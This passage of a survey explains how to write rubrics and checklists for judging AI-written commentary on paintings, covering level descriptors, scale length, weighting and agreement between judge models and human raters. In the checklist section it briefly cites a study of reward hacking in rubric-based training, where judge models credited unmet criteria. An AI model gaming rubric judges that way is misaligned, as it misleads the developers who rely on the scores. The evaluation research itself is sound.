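| Symbolism | 0.661 | 0.773 |
| Brushwork technique | 0.199 | 0.937 |
| Clear logic | 0.093 | 0.515 |
| Subjective or biased view | 0.674 | 0.341 |

The experts write a lot about history and symbols and little about brushwork, while a small model with 7 billion parameters writes about brushwork constantly. This difference may be real. Brushwork is central to Chinese painting theory, and a model can easily pick up the habit of mentioning it. The art historians may have seen less need to, perhaps because Castiglione mixed Chinese and European techniques. If so, a rubric based on Xie He's theory would reward remarks on brushwork that a rubric based on these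 nine historians' commentary would mostly ignore.

The score for clear logic is harder to believe. Yu and colleagues take it as a sign that experts reason less linearly. But the language model judged whether a text was *about* clear logic, and a well-argued essay on a court painting is about the painting. That wording works for "use of color" but not for a quality of the argument itself. Three annotators with graduate training in Chinese art history also scored the commentaries on all 38 labels. Comparing their scores for clear logic with the language model's would show whether the historians argue loosely or the method scored their writing incorrectly.

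The study also made resemblance to experts a target, which a fairly generic text could meet. A text counted as aligned with experts if its scores were close enough to the average for any one of the five types of critic, and one of those types covers broad description with no special focus. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 100% alignment and a composite score of 9.2 out of 10, the same as the human experts, when it was given background notes on Chinese painting and told to write as "Mama Zola", an invented Senegalese storyteller and textile artist.

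### Criteria for a single picture

General dimensions leave the judge to work out what they mean for each picture. A lenient judge might give commentary A some credit for the generic criterion "Places the work in its historical context", but A fails the item-specific criterion "Dates the painting to the Yuan dynasty". The judge needs much less knowledge of art history to apply the item-specific criterion, because an expert has already supplied the answer.

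Writing separate criteria for thousands of items takes a lot of work, so researchers often have a model draft them. *VISTA-BENCH* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,228 images containing text, such as menus, road signs and packaging. The models under test had to translate the text. Translation is narrower than commentary, but the method could work for commentary too.

First, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the text in each image and grouped the parts that belong together. People corrected the result, changing something in 42.7% of the images on average across the ten languages for which Lv and colleagues give figures. The model then drafted reference translations, which people also checked, and used the image, the corrected text and the references to draft a rubric. Its instructions were to describe required meanings rather than required words, to tie every criterion to a particular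 part of the source text, and not to demand background facts that the text doesn't contain. People reviewed and refined the drafts.

Each criterion has up to three kinds of entry: *expected* items that the translation must convey, *accepted* variants, and *forbidden* errors. For example, the rubric for an image of a medicinal paste package has six criteria. One expects the translation to give the quantity as 5 grams and to identify the product as an oral paste with the right active ingredient. It accepts any natural term for the paste but forbids translating the product as a tablet, an injection or toothpaste. The score for a criterion is the share of expected items that the translation conveys, or zero if the translation contains a forbidden error.

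The accepted variants solve much of the problem that reference-based metrics have with paraphrase. For the plum painting, a criterion on symbolism could expect "resilience" but also accept "endurance" or "strength in hardship", so the sentence "Flowering in snow, this tree was an emblem of endurance" would get full credit.

The quality of item-specific criteria depends on the people who check them. Lv and colleagues could not find fluent reviewers for every language, so in some cases people who knew a related language did the checking with dictionaries and AI tools. They give no figures for how well the reviewers agreed with each other. In their test of the judging on 440 images, two judge models ranked four translation models in the same order as three human annotators did, and their scores for each model differed from the human scores by less than two points on average. But the annotators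 and the judge models used the same rubrics, so they would have agreed even if both had overlooked something important that a rubric left out. Specialists can reduce this risk by revising the criteria, as they did for the benchmark XpertBench.

Expected points are usually harder to choose for commentary than for translation. A translator has to convey the text on a package, but critics can reasonably make different points about the same painting. If a rubric takes its expected points from one curator's reading, a second curator with a different, well-supported reading can lose marks. Lists of forbidden errors are easier to adapt to commentary, because curators who disagree about what the plum means can still agree that the painting isn't from the Tang dynasty.

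Authors can also draw forbidden errors from mistakes that models have made. Chen and colleagues treat these mistakes as a separate source of criteria, alongside the demands of the task and outside knowledge. The mistakes found with VULCA-Bench would be good material. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interpreted a Dutch market scene from the 1560s as a seventeenth-century meditation on death, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a Persian miniature for an Indian Mughal one.

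### Comparing scores across items

Rubrics written precisely for one picture make scores harder to compare across pictures. If a model meets 80% of the criteria for one painting and 60% for another, it may have understood the second less well, or the second rubric may be stricter. This makes it hard to tell whether a model is better at landscapes than at portraits. It does little harm when models are compared on the same pictures, because they all face the same rubrics.

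On VISTA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra's translations scored 83.7 for safety notices and 73.8 for transport images. This gap could mean that transport images are harder or that their rubrics are stricter. Lv and colleagues also tested four models that received the text already typed out and grouped, without the image. These models scored only 0.7 to 2.7 points lower on transport than on safety notices. Stricter rubrics should have lowered their scores too, so most of GPT-6 Astra's ten-point gap probably comes from the difficulty of reading the images.

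A benchmark for commentary could combine general and picture-specific criteria. Dimensions such as symbolism and historical context would stay the same for every picture, and an expert would list what matters under each one for a given picture. VISTA-Bench has a similar structure, with three dimensions (visual understanding, translation quality and use of knowledge) and separate criteria for each image. Sharing dimension names makes the results easier to read, but one picture's rubric may still be stricter than another's.

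### Many narrow dimensions or a few broad ones

Authors must also decide how finely to divide quality. Narrow dimensions make faults easier to find, but they reward breadth if each one counts equally. Suppose one critic mentions 21 of the 30 Chinese dimensions in a clause each, and another develops a single interpretation involving six. The first critic covers 70% of the dimensions and the second 20%, regardless of how well either argues.

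Narrow dimensions can also overlap. Chen and colleagues say that the criteria in a rubric should be independent, but this is hard with art. A good sentence on how the snow gives the plum its meaning might count towards visual detail, symbolism and artistic conception.

Scoring dimensions separately is useful only if the scores sometimes lead to different conclusions, which a single total would hide. In VISTA-Bench, scores for translation quality correlate at 0.99 with scores for both visual understanding and use of knowledge. This is partly because the twelve models range from very weak to very strong, and strong models tend to be better at everything. Separate scores are more informative when models are closer in ability. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 27B have almost the same score for visual understanding, but Claude is six points ahead on knowledge and eight on translation. In VULCA-Bench,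 GPT-4o has the second-highest coverage of five models on the lower two levels but only the fourth-highest on the upper three.

Broad dimensions make it easier for judges to credit remarks that nobody foresaw, but judges may understand the dimensions differently. "Flavor", from the 1961 study, is an extreme case. The researchers could tell from the grades that readers were responding to something, but it is hard to say what an essay must contain to have flavor.

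Experts may rely on many qualities of this kind. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked twelve lecturers at two British universities to think aloud as they graded two assignments. The lecturers judged each piece of work as a whole instead of adding up its parts. Many didn't use the written criteria at all, and those who did mostly used them to check or justify a grade they had already settled on. *Let’s stop the pretence of consistent marking* (2016) likewise describes university assessors' decisions as so "complex, intuitive and tacit that variability is inevitable". If curators work the same way, the reasons they give for preferring a commentary may be incomplete, which would make a rubric built from them incomplete too.

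Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, sees a limit to any criteria set in advance. Relying on expert intuition alone also has drawbacks. *You can see the quality in front of your eyes*, a paper on academic standards, accepts that formal criteria describe real grading poorly, but finds that the alternatives fail to meet demands for reliability, transparency and fairness. A benchmark must meet the same demands, since developers whose model scores badly will want to know why.

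Rubric authors can check whether they have left out an important dimension. They find pairs of commentaries that receive the same score on every dimension, then ask several experts which commentary in each pair is better overall. If the experts consistently agree, they are responding to a quality that the rubric doesn't score.

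## How is a multi-level scale written?

Once authors have chosen their dimensions, they have to describe each level of each one. A developer learns very little from a mark of 3 out of 5 for technique unless someone has written down what a commentary needs to earn a 3.

### What a level descriptor must do

A descriptor should name something that a judge can find in the commentary. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch take this principle from educational measurement and illustrate it by contrasting "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" with "demonstrates excellent research," which leaves each judge to decide what counts as excellent.

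Many scales have five levels that differ only by an adverb. Here is an invented scale of that kind for technique in painting, next to one whose levels differ by evidence:

| Level | Different adverbs | Different evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discusses technique very poorly | Doesn't mention how the artist worked |
| 2 | Discusses technique rather poorly | Names the medium or praises the handling, but describes nothing the artist did |
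| 3 | Discusses technique adequately | Describes one thing the artist did with the brush or ink |
| 4 | Discusses technique well | Also says what effect this has in the picture |
| 5 | Discusses technique extremely well | Also compares it with another way of painting the same thing |

Commentary A calls the brushwork "masterly and full of life". A judge who likes the commentary's confident tone could give it a 4 on the left-hand scale, and a stricter judge could give it a 2. It can only get a 2 on the right-hand scale, because it doesn't describe any brushstrokes.

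Adjacent levels also need a clear boundary. A good test is whether a judge can say what a commentary would have to add to move up one level. Commentary A would reach level 3 on the right-hand scale if it said that the artist painted the bark with a dry brush, but a judge using the left-hand scale couldn't say what A would have to add.

Finally, each dimension should cover one quality. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of a criterion that combines two, "accurate and well-written". Commentary A is easy to read but gets the dynasty wrong, so no level on such a scale would fit it.

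*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares dimensions within the same rubric and offers some evidence that judge models agree more closely with human raters when the level descriptions refer to something visible in the text. The judges did worse where a level seemed to depend on the raters' outside knowledge, such as how well language learners usually write. The data can't show whether this was because the models read the descriptions too literally or for another reason, such as a reluctance to give top marks.

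Clear wording isn't enough, though. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made judge models agree more with each other but not with people. Descriptors also have to name the evidence an expert would look for, which may not be the easiest to see. A response can meet a requirement for three peer-reviewed sources with irrelevant ones, and a scale that counts visual details will reward a long list.

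### Five levels for color contrast

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *KidsArtBench*, published full descriptors for nine dimensions of children's art. Their scale is for scoring the artworks themselves, not text about them, but the problems of wording are the same. The collection has 1,046 works by children aged 5 to 15, mostly from eastern China. At least two art educators from a group of twelve scored each work from 1 to 5, and a senior expert settled their differences. In shortened form, the levels for color contrast are:

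| Level | Use of color contrast |
|---|---|
| 5 | Masterful, with a striking effect |
| 4 | Effective, though the contrast may be weaker |
| 3 | Some contrast, but not used effectively |
| 2 | Minimal contrast, with a lackluster effect |
| 1 | No effective contrast, so the picture fails to engage |

These levels combine how much contrast there is with how well it works. The two often go together, but a child painting a foggy morning in soft greys may use very little contrast on purpose, and another child may put clashing colors everywhere to no effect.

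The boundaries between levels are also unclear. A picture with some contrast that doesn't work fits level 3, but also level 1, because it has no *effective* contrast. Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in the words "effectively" and "masterfully". The scale for picture organization has a similar problem at the bottom, where a level 2 picture "shows poor organization" and a level 1 picture "is poorly organized".

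An author could rewrite the upper levels to describe visible evidence. At level 3, areas of clearly different color would meet, but not around the main subject. At level 4, the contrast would make the main subject stand out. At level 5, the child would also have kept the other colors more muted so that the subject draws the eye first. This version would still score the foggy morning too low, so the author would have to decide whether a deliberately muted picture should get a low score for contrast or none.

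Experienced people can sometimes apply vague levels well. When two art teachers rescored the test pictures for color contrast, one matched the reference scores on 84% of the pictures and the other on 92% (quadratic kappas of 0.72 and 0.77). The teachers probably knew from their classrooms what effective contrast looks like in a child's picture. But such knowledge doesn't always lead to agreement. On picture organization, one teacher matched the reference on 92% of the pictures and the other on only 44%.

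Judge models had more trouble with color contrast. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best overall of the models that Ye and colleagues tested by prompting alone, matched the reference on 51% of the pictures, with a kappa of 0.34. Still, the descriptors helped, since results were worse on all nine dimensions when the researchers gave models only a dimension's name and a one-sentence definition.

### A scale for symbolism

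Here is an invented scale for rating how well a commentary interprets symbolism. The last column gives an *anchor* for each level, which is a sample commentary that shows judges what that level looks like.

| Level | What the commentary must show | Anchor for the plum painting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no meaning or mood for anything in the picture | "A plum branch with flowers and snow." |
| 2 | Names a mood or idea that the picture suggests, but no symbol | "The bare paper makes the branch look lonely." |
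| 3 | Gives a meaning for the subject but doesn't connect it to anything in the picture | "In Chinese art, the plum stands for resilience." |
| 4 | Gives a meaning and connects it to a visible detail | "The plum stands for resilience, and here it flowers with snow on the branch." |
| 5 | Also explains what this picture does with the usual meaning | "The plum stands for resilience, and here it flowers with snow on the branch. The artist shows nothing else growing, so its resilience looks solitary." |

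Judges would also need a few rules. A meaning should count only if a specialist would accept it, so "the plum stands for wealth" gets no credit. The rubric's author can list accepted meanings for each picture, as VISTA-Bench does for translations. The visible detail and its meaning may be in neighboring sentences. A wrong date doesn't affect this scale, because dates are scored under historical accuracy.

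Level 2 is the weakest part of the scale. A remark about mood isn't really half of a symbolic reading, and some curators would put it under another dimension. The level separates writers who have begun to interpret the picture from those who only list what is in it.

### Scoring the two commentaries

The symbolism scale and the evidence-based technique scale cover two of five dimensions for the invented commentaries. The other three need only short definitions here:

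- **Description:** a 5 covers the main things in the picture and how the artist arranged them, and a 4 leaves out one of these.
- **Historical accuracy:** a 1 contains a serious error and a 2 a minor one. A 3 makes no historical claim, a 4 gives the correct period, and a 5 also adds relevant context.
- **Expression:** a 5 is clear throughout and has no wasted or misplaced sentence, and a 4 is clear but has one such sentence.

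| Dimension | A | Reason | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 4 | Names the branch, flowers and snow, but not their arrangement | 4 | Describes the arrangement closely, but misses the snow |
| Technique | 2 | Mentions ink and praises the brushwork, but describes no stroke | 2 | Mentions ink and the dark wood, but not how the artist painted it |
| Symbolism | 4 | Gives the plum's meaning and mentions the snow on the flowering branch | 2 | Finds the picture calm, but names no symbol |
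| Historical accuracy | 1 | Dates a Yuan painting to the Tang dynasty | 3 | Makes no historical claim |
| Expression | 4 | Clear, but the sentence on brushwork interrupts the description | 4 | Clear, but the last sentence adds little |
| **Average** | **3.0** | | **3.0** | |

The two commentaries get the same average for different reasons. Commentaries can differ even when they get the same level. Both of these get a 4 for description, but they leave out different things.

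The tie also depends on how the author wrote the levels. If a mood didn't qualify for level 2 in symbolism, B would drop to level 1 and its average would fall to 2.8. If omitting history scored 1 instead of 3, B's average would be 2.6. Neither change would affect A. An author who finds a result like this should ask experts whether a commentary that omits history belongs two levels above one that gets the dynasty wrong.

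### Choosing anchors

Anchors help with cases that a descriptor leaves open. For example, the level 4 descriptor for symbolism doesn't specify how explicit the connection to a visible detail has to be. The anchor shows that mentioning the snow next to the meaning is enough, which is roughly what A does.

The best anchors come from real commentaries. Several experts can score a set of commentaries independently, and the rubric's author can keep the ones they agree on. A pair of borderline cases, with a sentence on why one is a 3 and the other a 4, is especially useful because judging is hardest at the boundaries between levels.

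The table's anchors for levels 4 and 5 are much longer than the rest, so a judge could learn from them to reward length. Commentary B would make a good second anchor for level 2 because it has 70 words and still names no symbol. Anchors should also come from several pictures, since five sentences about a plum branch give little help in judging commentary on a Dutch market scene.

The evidence on whether anchors help judge models is mixed. When Ye and colleagues added two example pictures to the prompt, one with a score of 1 and one with a score of 5, the models did worse than with descriptors alone. One possible reason is that most of the children's pictures score 3 or 4, and examples from the two ends of the scale don't show where the boundary between those levels is. But *Agreement Without Alignment* cites a 2026 study by Huynh and colleagues on essay scoring and instruction following,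 in which representative examples tended to bring models' judgments closer to human ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch found only small effects when they removed the three scored examples per criterion from the prompt for judging their chatbot conversations. Exact agreement with the reference labels fell by 0.6 percentage points for one judge and 2.7 for another, and rose by 2.1 for the weakest judge. They ran each version once, so differences this small could be chance.

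### How many levels?

Early benchmarks for writing about images used short scales. Q-Bench, on image quality, and AesBench, on image aesthetics, scored models' descriptions from 0 to 2. Three levels are easy to define, but they leave little room to separate a good commentary from an excellent one. Later papers mostly used longer scales, such as the 0 to 3 scale for depth in the photo-critique study and the 0 to 5 scale in StreamCoach. Others, such as VISTA-Bench, replaced scales with criteria specific to each item.

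*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of scales. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The tasks included rating how similar two sentences are, how toxic a text is, and how good a summary or a chatbot's answer is. Each student and model scored every item three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used each scale in a separate session, with about a week or more between sessions, so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier scores.

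The researchers then compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average. They used the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation.

| Scale | Human-model agreement (intraclass correlation) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, but the differences were small. The average gap was 0.56 points on the 0–5 scale and 1.22 points on the 0–10 scale, equivalent to 0.61 points out of 5. The choice of judge mattered more. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral-7B.

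The ranking of the scales also changed with the task. The 0–5 scale came first on four of the six benchmarks. MT-Bench consists of open-ended questions to chatbots and is probably the closest of the six to commentary. On that benchmark, the 0–10 scale came first with 0.570, ahead of 0–5 with 0.517 and 0–100 with 0.470. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only 25 items.

The low result for 0–10 may also be partly due to the particular people in the study. The six men agreed with the models much less on 0–10 (0.751) than on 0–5 (0.839), while the six women's agreement fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with each other on 0–10 than on the other scales. With six people in each group, one or two who used the 0–10 scale unusually could have caused much of the drop.

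More importantly for rubric authors, Li and colleagues compared scales with different numeric ranges, not different numbers of defined levels. Raters could give fractions on every scale, such as 3.4 on the 0–5 scale. Most of the prompts listed things to consider but didn't describe the levels, and the MT-Bench prompts only labeled bands of scores with words such as "average" and "good". The study therefore can't show whether five well-written levels work better than ten.

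Li and colleagues found that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable. They converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and checked whether they matched. On toxicity, the average agreement between a model's scores on different scales was 0.949. On MT-Bench, the average was only 0.740, and the figure for Mistral-7B was 0.479. Changing the scale on an open-ended task therefore changed which answers a model scored higher, or by how much, even after the scores were converted to a common range.

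Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics of five to ten levels for *PersistBench*, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, for instance by bringing up the user's school days in answer to a medical question. To choose a scale for how serious such failures are, they had three judge models score 30 samples with these rubrics.

| Levels | Exact agreement among the judges | Normalized variance |
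|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.088 |

Five levels gave the best results, and Pulipaka and colleagues adopted them. But exact agreement nearly always falls as levels are added, because judges have more ways to differ. Normalized variance adjusts for the number of levels, and on that measure five levels did only slightly better than seven. The comparison also used only 30 samples, so 40% is 12 samples and 33.3% is 10. It measures agreement among models, which could agree on the wrong level.

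Pulipaka and colleagues later compared their chosen judge with human annotators on the five-level scale. For each of two kinds of failure, the judge gave the same level as a human annotator on 54% of samples. It came within one level on 88% of samples for the first kind and 84% for the second. For a third question, whether a chatbot had used all, some or none of the relevant memories, they used three levels because finer distinctions were hard to validate. The judge matched the median human score on 80% of 40 samples. Agreement may be higher here both because fewer levels make matches easier and because the levels are defined by evidence that a judge can check.

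### When a judge skips the middle

A scale with five levels can work as if it had fewer. Rao and Callison-Burch found this when they used Gemini 3 Flash to judge their 100 chatbot conversations, which a language model had written. Each of the four ordinal criteria had four levels, with labels such as "somewhat satisfied" and "very satisfied". Across these criteria, the judge chose the same level as the reference label 44% of the time and came within one level 87% of the time.

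Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale. Gemini did so on 85 of the 100 conversations, but a judge who answered "somewhat dissatisfied" every time would have done so on 81.

Most of the judge's errors involved the middle levels. Of the 28 conversations with the reference label "somewhat satisfied", it labeled 27 "very satisfied" and none "somewhat satisfied". Of the 26 answers with the reference label "moderately specific", it labeled 21 "very specific" and the other five not applicable. Most of these errors were upward, so the judge was rating too high as well as avoiding the middle levels.

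The labels may be part of the problem, since "somewhat" and "very" don't specify what evidence a judge should look for. The instructions may also have contributed. The current version of the software instructs judges not to choose a middle option just because they are uncertain, and if the judge in the experiment had a similar instruction, it may have overapplied it. But the labels were still usable. When 50 of the conversations were labeled a second time under the same guidelines, the new satisfaction labels had a quadratic kappa of 0.78 with the reference labels, compared with 0.65 for Gemini on all 100.

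Rao and Callison-Burch suggest trying scales with fewer levels, but they didn't test any. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that judge models agreed with people about 20 percentage points more often with yes-or-no grading than with three-level grading.

The scale comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Pulipaka and colleagues, and the chatbot conversations, used only text. Ye and colleagues used pictures but kept to five levels. None of these studies tested how many levels suit commentary on images. Until someone does, rubric writers can use the descriptors to choose the number. If they can't write a sentence that separates a 6 from a 7, or can't find a real commentary that belongs at one level and not the other, the scale has too many levels.

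### Half points

Judges who hesitate between two levels often want to give a half point. Half points turn a five-level scale into one with nine levels, four of which have no descriptor. They also make scores harder to interpret, because a 3.5 can mean either that the commentary falls between two levels or that the judge is unsure which one it has reached. In their instructions to raters, Li and colleagues allowed fractions for both purposes.

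Half points can change results. Commentary A mentions the snow and says that the plum blooms in winter, but it never says that the snow shows the season. A careful judge might give it 3.5 for symbolism instead of 4. Its average would drop to 2.9, just behind B. An author who allows half points should specify in the rubric when to use them, for example when a commentary implies a connection to a visible detail but doesn't state it.

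A model can also produce fractional scores from its own uncertainty. Ye and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability of each level and predict the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities. An even split between levels 3 and 4 gives 3.5, but an even split between 1 and 5 gives 3, a level to which the model may have assigned a very low probability.

### Why averages assume equal steps

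The steps on an ordinal scale need not be equal in size, but averaging treats them as if they were.

The two commentaries show why this matters. They have the same levels for description, technique and expression. On symbolism and historical accuracy, A has a 4 and a 1, while B has a 2 and a 3. Their averages are equal only if the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2. Other values for the five levels keep them in the same order but break the tie:

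| Values for levels 1 to 5 | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The second row might suit someone who thinks connecting a symbol to the picture is the hardest step for a critic. The third might suit someone who cares most about avoiding serious errors. Averaging across dimensions also assumes that a step on one scale is worth as much as a step on another, so gaining two levels on symbolism makes up for losing two on historical accuracy.

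Rao and Callison-Burch's software makes the assumption of equal spacing easier to see, because rubric authors assign a value to every level. For the chatbot conversations, the values were equally spaced at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A rubric author who has asked experts how much each step matters could enter different values.

The median, or middle score, doesn't depend on the size of the steps. It is 4 for A and 3 for B, so A would rank higher. But A's median would be 4 whether its date was right or wrong.

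## When does a checklist serve better than a scale?

On the five scales, the two plum commentaries tied at 3.0, and the tie depended on how far apart the levels were. A checklist replaces the levels with yes-or-no statements. It works well for points that a specialist can specify in advance and a judge can check by reading the commentary, such as whether it gives the right period. It works less well for qualities that come in degrees or belong to the whole text, such as how convincing an interpretation is.

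### Splitting a quality into criteria

*Xpertbench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks in fields from finance to the humanities, sets three rules for the experts who write its criteria. Each criterion must be *atomic*, meaning that it covers a single requirement. To be checkable, it must also say exactly what the answer should contain, and a judge must be able to label it true or false without ambiguity. The criterion "Dates the painting to the Yuan dynasty" follows all three rules.

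Judge models often go wrong on criteria that have several parts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which a judge model marked a criterion as met but three stronger models all marked it as not met. In 36% of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted something related but less precise. The judges had been instructed to require every part of a criterion, so splitting a compound criterion is probably safer than relying on an instruction.

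All three mistakes are easy to make with commentary A. A judge might accept "The brushwork is masterly" as naming a brush technique, though the match is imprecise. If a single criterion asked for both the medium and a technique, A might pass just for mentioning ink.

An author can also split items too finely, for example by dividing A's remark on resilience into "says what the plum means", "mentions the snow" and "mentions winter". If each were worth as much as the correct period, symbolism would count three times as much as history, perhaps unintentionally. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns against both double-counting and excessive splitting in its instructions for writing image-specific checklists. An author can avoid this problem by deciding how many points symbolism should carry before dividing it up.

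Two quick tests catch badly written criteria. The same instructions call for checking that a reference answer meets every essential criterion, since any criterion it fails is wrong or unnecessary. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark on summarizing medical evidence, gives the judge an empty answer, which should meet no criteria. In the first run, on 14 of 30 items, the judge decided that the empty answer met the criterion for refusing to answer. The researchers reworded that criterion to require an explicit refusal, and all 745 criteria then passed the test.

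### Positive and negative points

The best-known source of the usual scoring rule is HealthBench (2025), a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which describes the rule in detail, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the benchmark and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a median of about 11 criteria per conversation.

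A positive criterion describes something the answer should contain, and a negative criterion describes a fault, so "met" is good for the first kind and bad for the second. If a judge marks "states a wrong period" as met, the commentary contains the mistake and loses points. Judges can easily get this backwards, and the grading prompt in *M⋆* (2026) includes an instruction to report whether the fault is present rather than whether the answer is good.

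The score for one text is

score = points of all met criteria ÷ sum of the positive points.

Negative points can lower the top of this fraction but never affect the bottom, so a text that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1. Here is an invented checklist for the plum painting:

| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies plum blossom in ink | +5 | Met | Met |
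| Names a specific visible brush technique | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Ties the winter symbolism to something visible | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Gives the correct period | +7 | Not met | Not met |
| States a wrong period | −6 | Met | Not met |
| **Total, out of 25** | | **7** | **5** |
| **Score** | | **0.28** | **0.20** |

Commentary A scores slightly higher. Its dating mistake lowers its score by 13 points, because it misses the 7 points for the right period and loses 6 for the wrong one. With the correct date it would score 20/25, or 0.80. Commentary B also misses the 7 points but is not penalized for leaving the date out. The author has to choose the size of the penalty deliberately, since the ranking depends on it. A penalty of 8 would produce a tie, and anything larger would put B ahead.

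One doubtful verdict can matter even more on a checklist. A judge who isn't sure that commentary A connects the snow with winter can take off half a point on the symbolism scale. On the checklist, the judge must give all 8 points or none, and giving none lowers A's score from 0.28 to −0.04.

Papers differ in how they treat scores below 0. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, HealthBench lets a single conversation score below 0 and limits only the average over all conversations to the range 0 to 1. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same order of steps for the related benchmark HealthBench Professional. But the pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) and the formula in *M⋆* limit the score of each response. If a model scores −0.4 on one painting and 0.6 on another, its average is 0.10 when only the average is limited and 0.30 when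 each score is limited. Limiting each score hides how bad the worst commentaries are, so a benchmark should state which version it uses.

Mahmoud and colleagues use a different formula, in which a text earns points for every fault it avoids. They divide by the sum of all the points, ignoring minus signs. Commentary A would then score 13/31, or 0.42, and B would score 11/31, or 0.35. The ranking of commentaries on any one picture stays the same, but an empty commentary would score 6/31, or 0.19, because it doesn't give a wrong date.

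### Choosing the weights

In *Xpertbench*, a language model drafts the criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer, and experts then develop the final list. Most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria. The experts label each one Essential, Important or Optional and give it a weight from 1 to 10, with no rule about how many may have a high weight. At least one other expert in the field reviews the list, including the weights.

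The *Xpertbench* score is the total weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria. It has no negative points, so an error lowers the score only if a criterion requires the correct fact or the absence of the error. Without the penalty for a wrong period, commentary A would score 13/25, or 0.52, and would lose no more for its false date than B loses for giving none.

*ResearchRubrics*, which tests AI systems that search the web and write long reports, uses negative points. It has 2,593 criteria for 101 requests, weighted from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 or 5 in either direction mark criteria its writers consider mandatory, such as including a fact without which the report would be fundamentally flawed or avoiding an error that would make it harmful. Smaller weights mark optional qualities and lesser faults. People wrote and reviewed all the criteria. They had strong backgrounds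 in science and technology and worked on subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in the subject of every request.

*WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, penalizes failure by a different amount than it rewards success. An answer gains 6 points for passing one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 point for failing a formatting criterion. The rubric also combines a checklist with scales by giving 4 of its 23 criteria three levels, which allows partial credit.

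Even careful weights let strengths make up for weaknesses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the points by meeting several easier ones. In a checklist with one Essential criterion worth 10 and five Optional ones worth 3 each, a commentary can fail the Essential criterion and still score 15/25, or 0.60. Labeling a criterion "Essential" doesn't prevent this unless the checklist's author also makes it a condition for passing.

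### Why two verdicts produce more agreement than three

*ResearchRubrics* had judge models mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied (for half the points) or not satisfied, and compared their verdicts with those of nine human annotators on 303 reports. It measured agreement with macro F1, which scores how well the verdicts match for each type of verdict and averages the results. Macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three verdicts, and rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when every "partially satisfied" was counted as "not satisfied".

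Part of this gain is arithmetic. If a person's verdict is "partially satisfied" and the model's is "not satisfied", merging those two categories turns a disagreement into a match. Merging never turns a match into a disagreement, so the share of identical verdicts can only rise or stay the same. Chance agreement is also more common when there are fewer options. Two judges who guess at random, using each verdict equally often, will match a third of the time with three verdicts and half the time with two.

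A rough correction for chance suggests that some of the improvement is real. If guessing would score a third with three verdicts and a half with two, the average results become about 0.32 and 0.46 respectively, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures are approximate because the true chance levels depend on how often the judges used each verdict.

Merging the verdicts didn't change the ranking of the three systems. Google's system scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it, OpenAI's 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's 56.6% and 48.7%. But a middle verdict sometimes carries information that affects a ranking. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the tool use of AI agents, also reduced three verdicts to two, and the new ranking of the judges was almost unrelated to the old one (rank correlation 0.03). This is an extreme case, because the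 researchers counted every middle verdict as correct, which favored judges that hedged. They recommend keeping all three verdicts.

For commentary, it is usually better to write a criterion that needs only two verdicts than to collect three verdicts and merge them into two afterwards. If judges keep wanting to call "ties the winter symbolism to something visible" partially met, the author can split it into "gives the plum's meaning" and "says which visible detail shows the winter setting". Commentary A meets only the first, so it gets partial credit without a middle verdict.

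Adding a few examples in brackets to a criterion also helps a little, raising macro F1 in *ResearchRubrics* by 1 to 4 points. But having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points. The researchers suggest that the rewriting shifted the meaning or emphasis, so an author who uses a model to polish a checklist should compare the new wording with the old.

### Yes-or-no judgments against rival critiques

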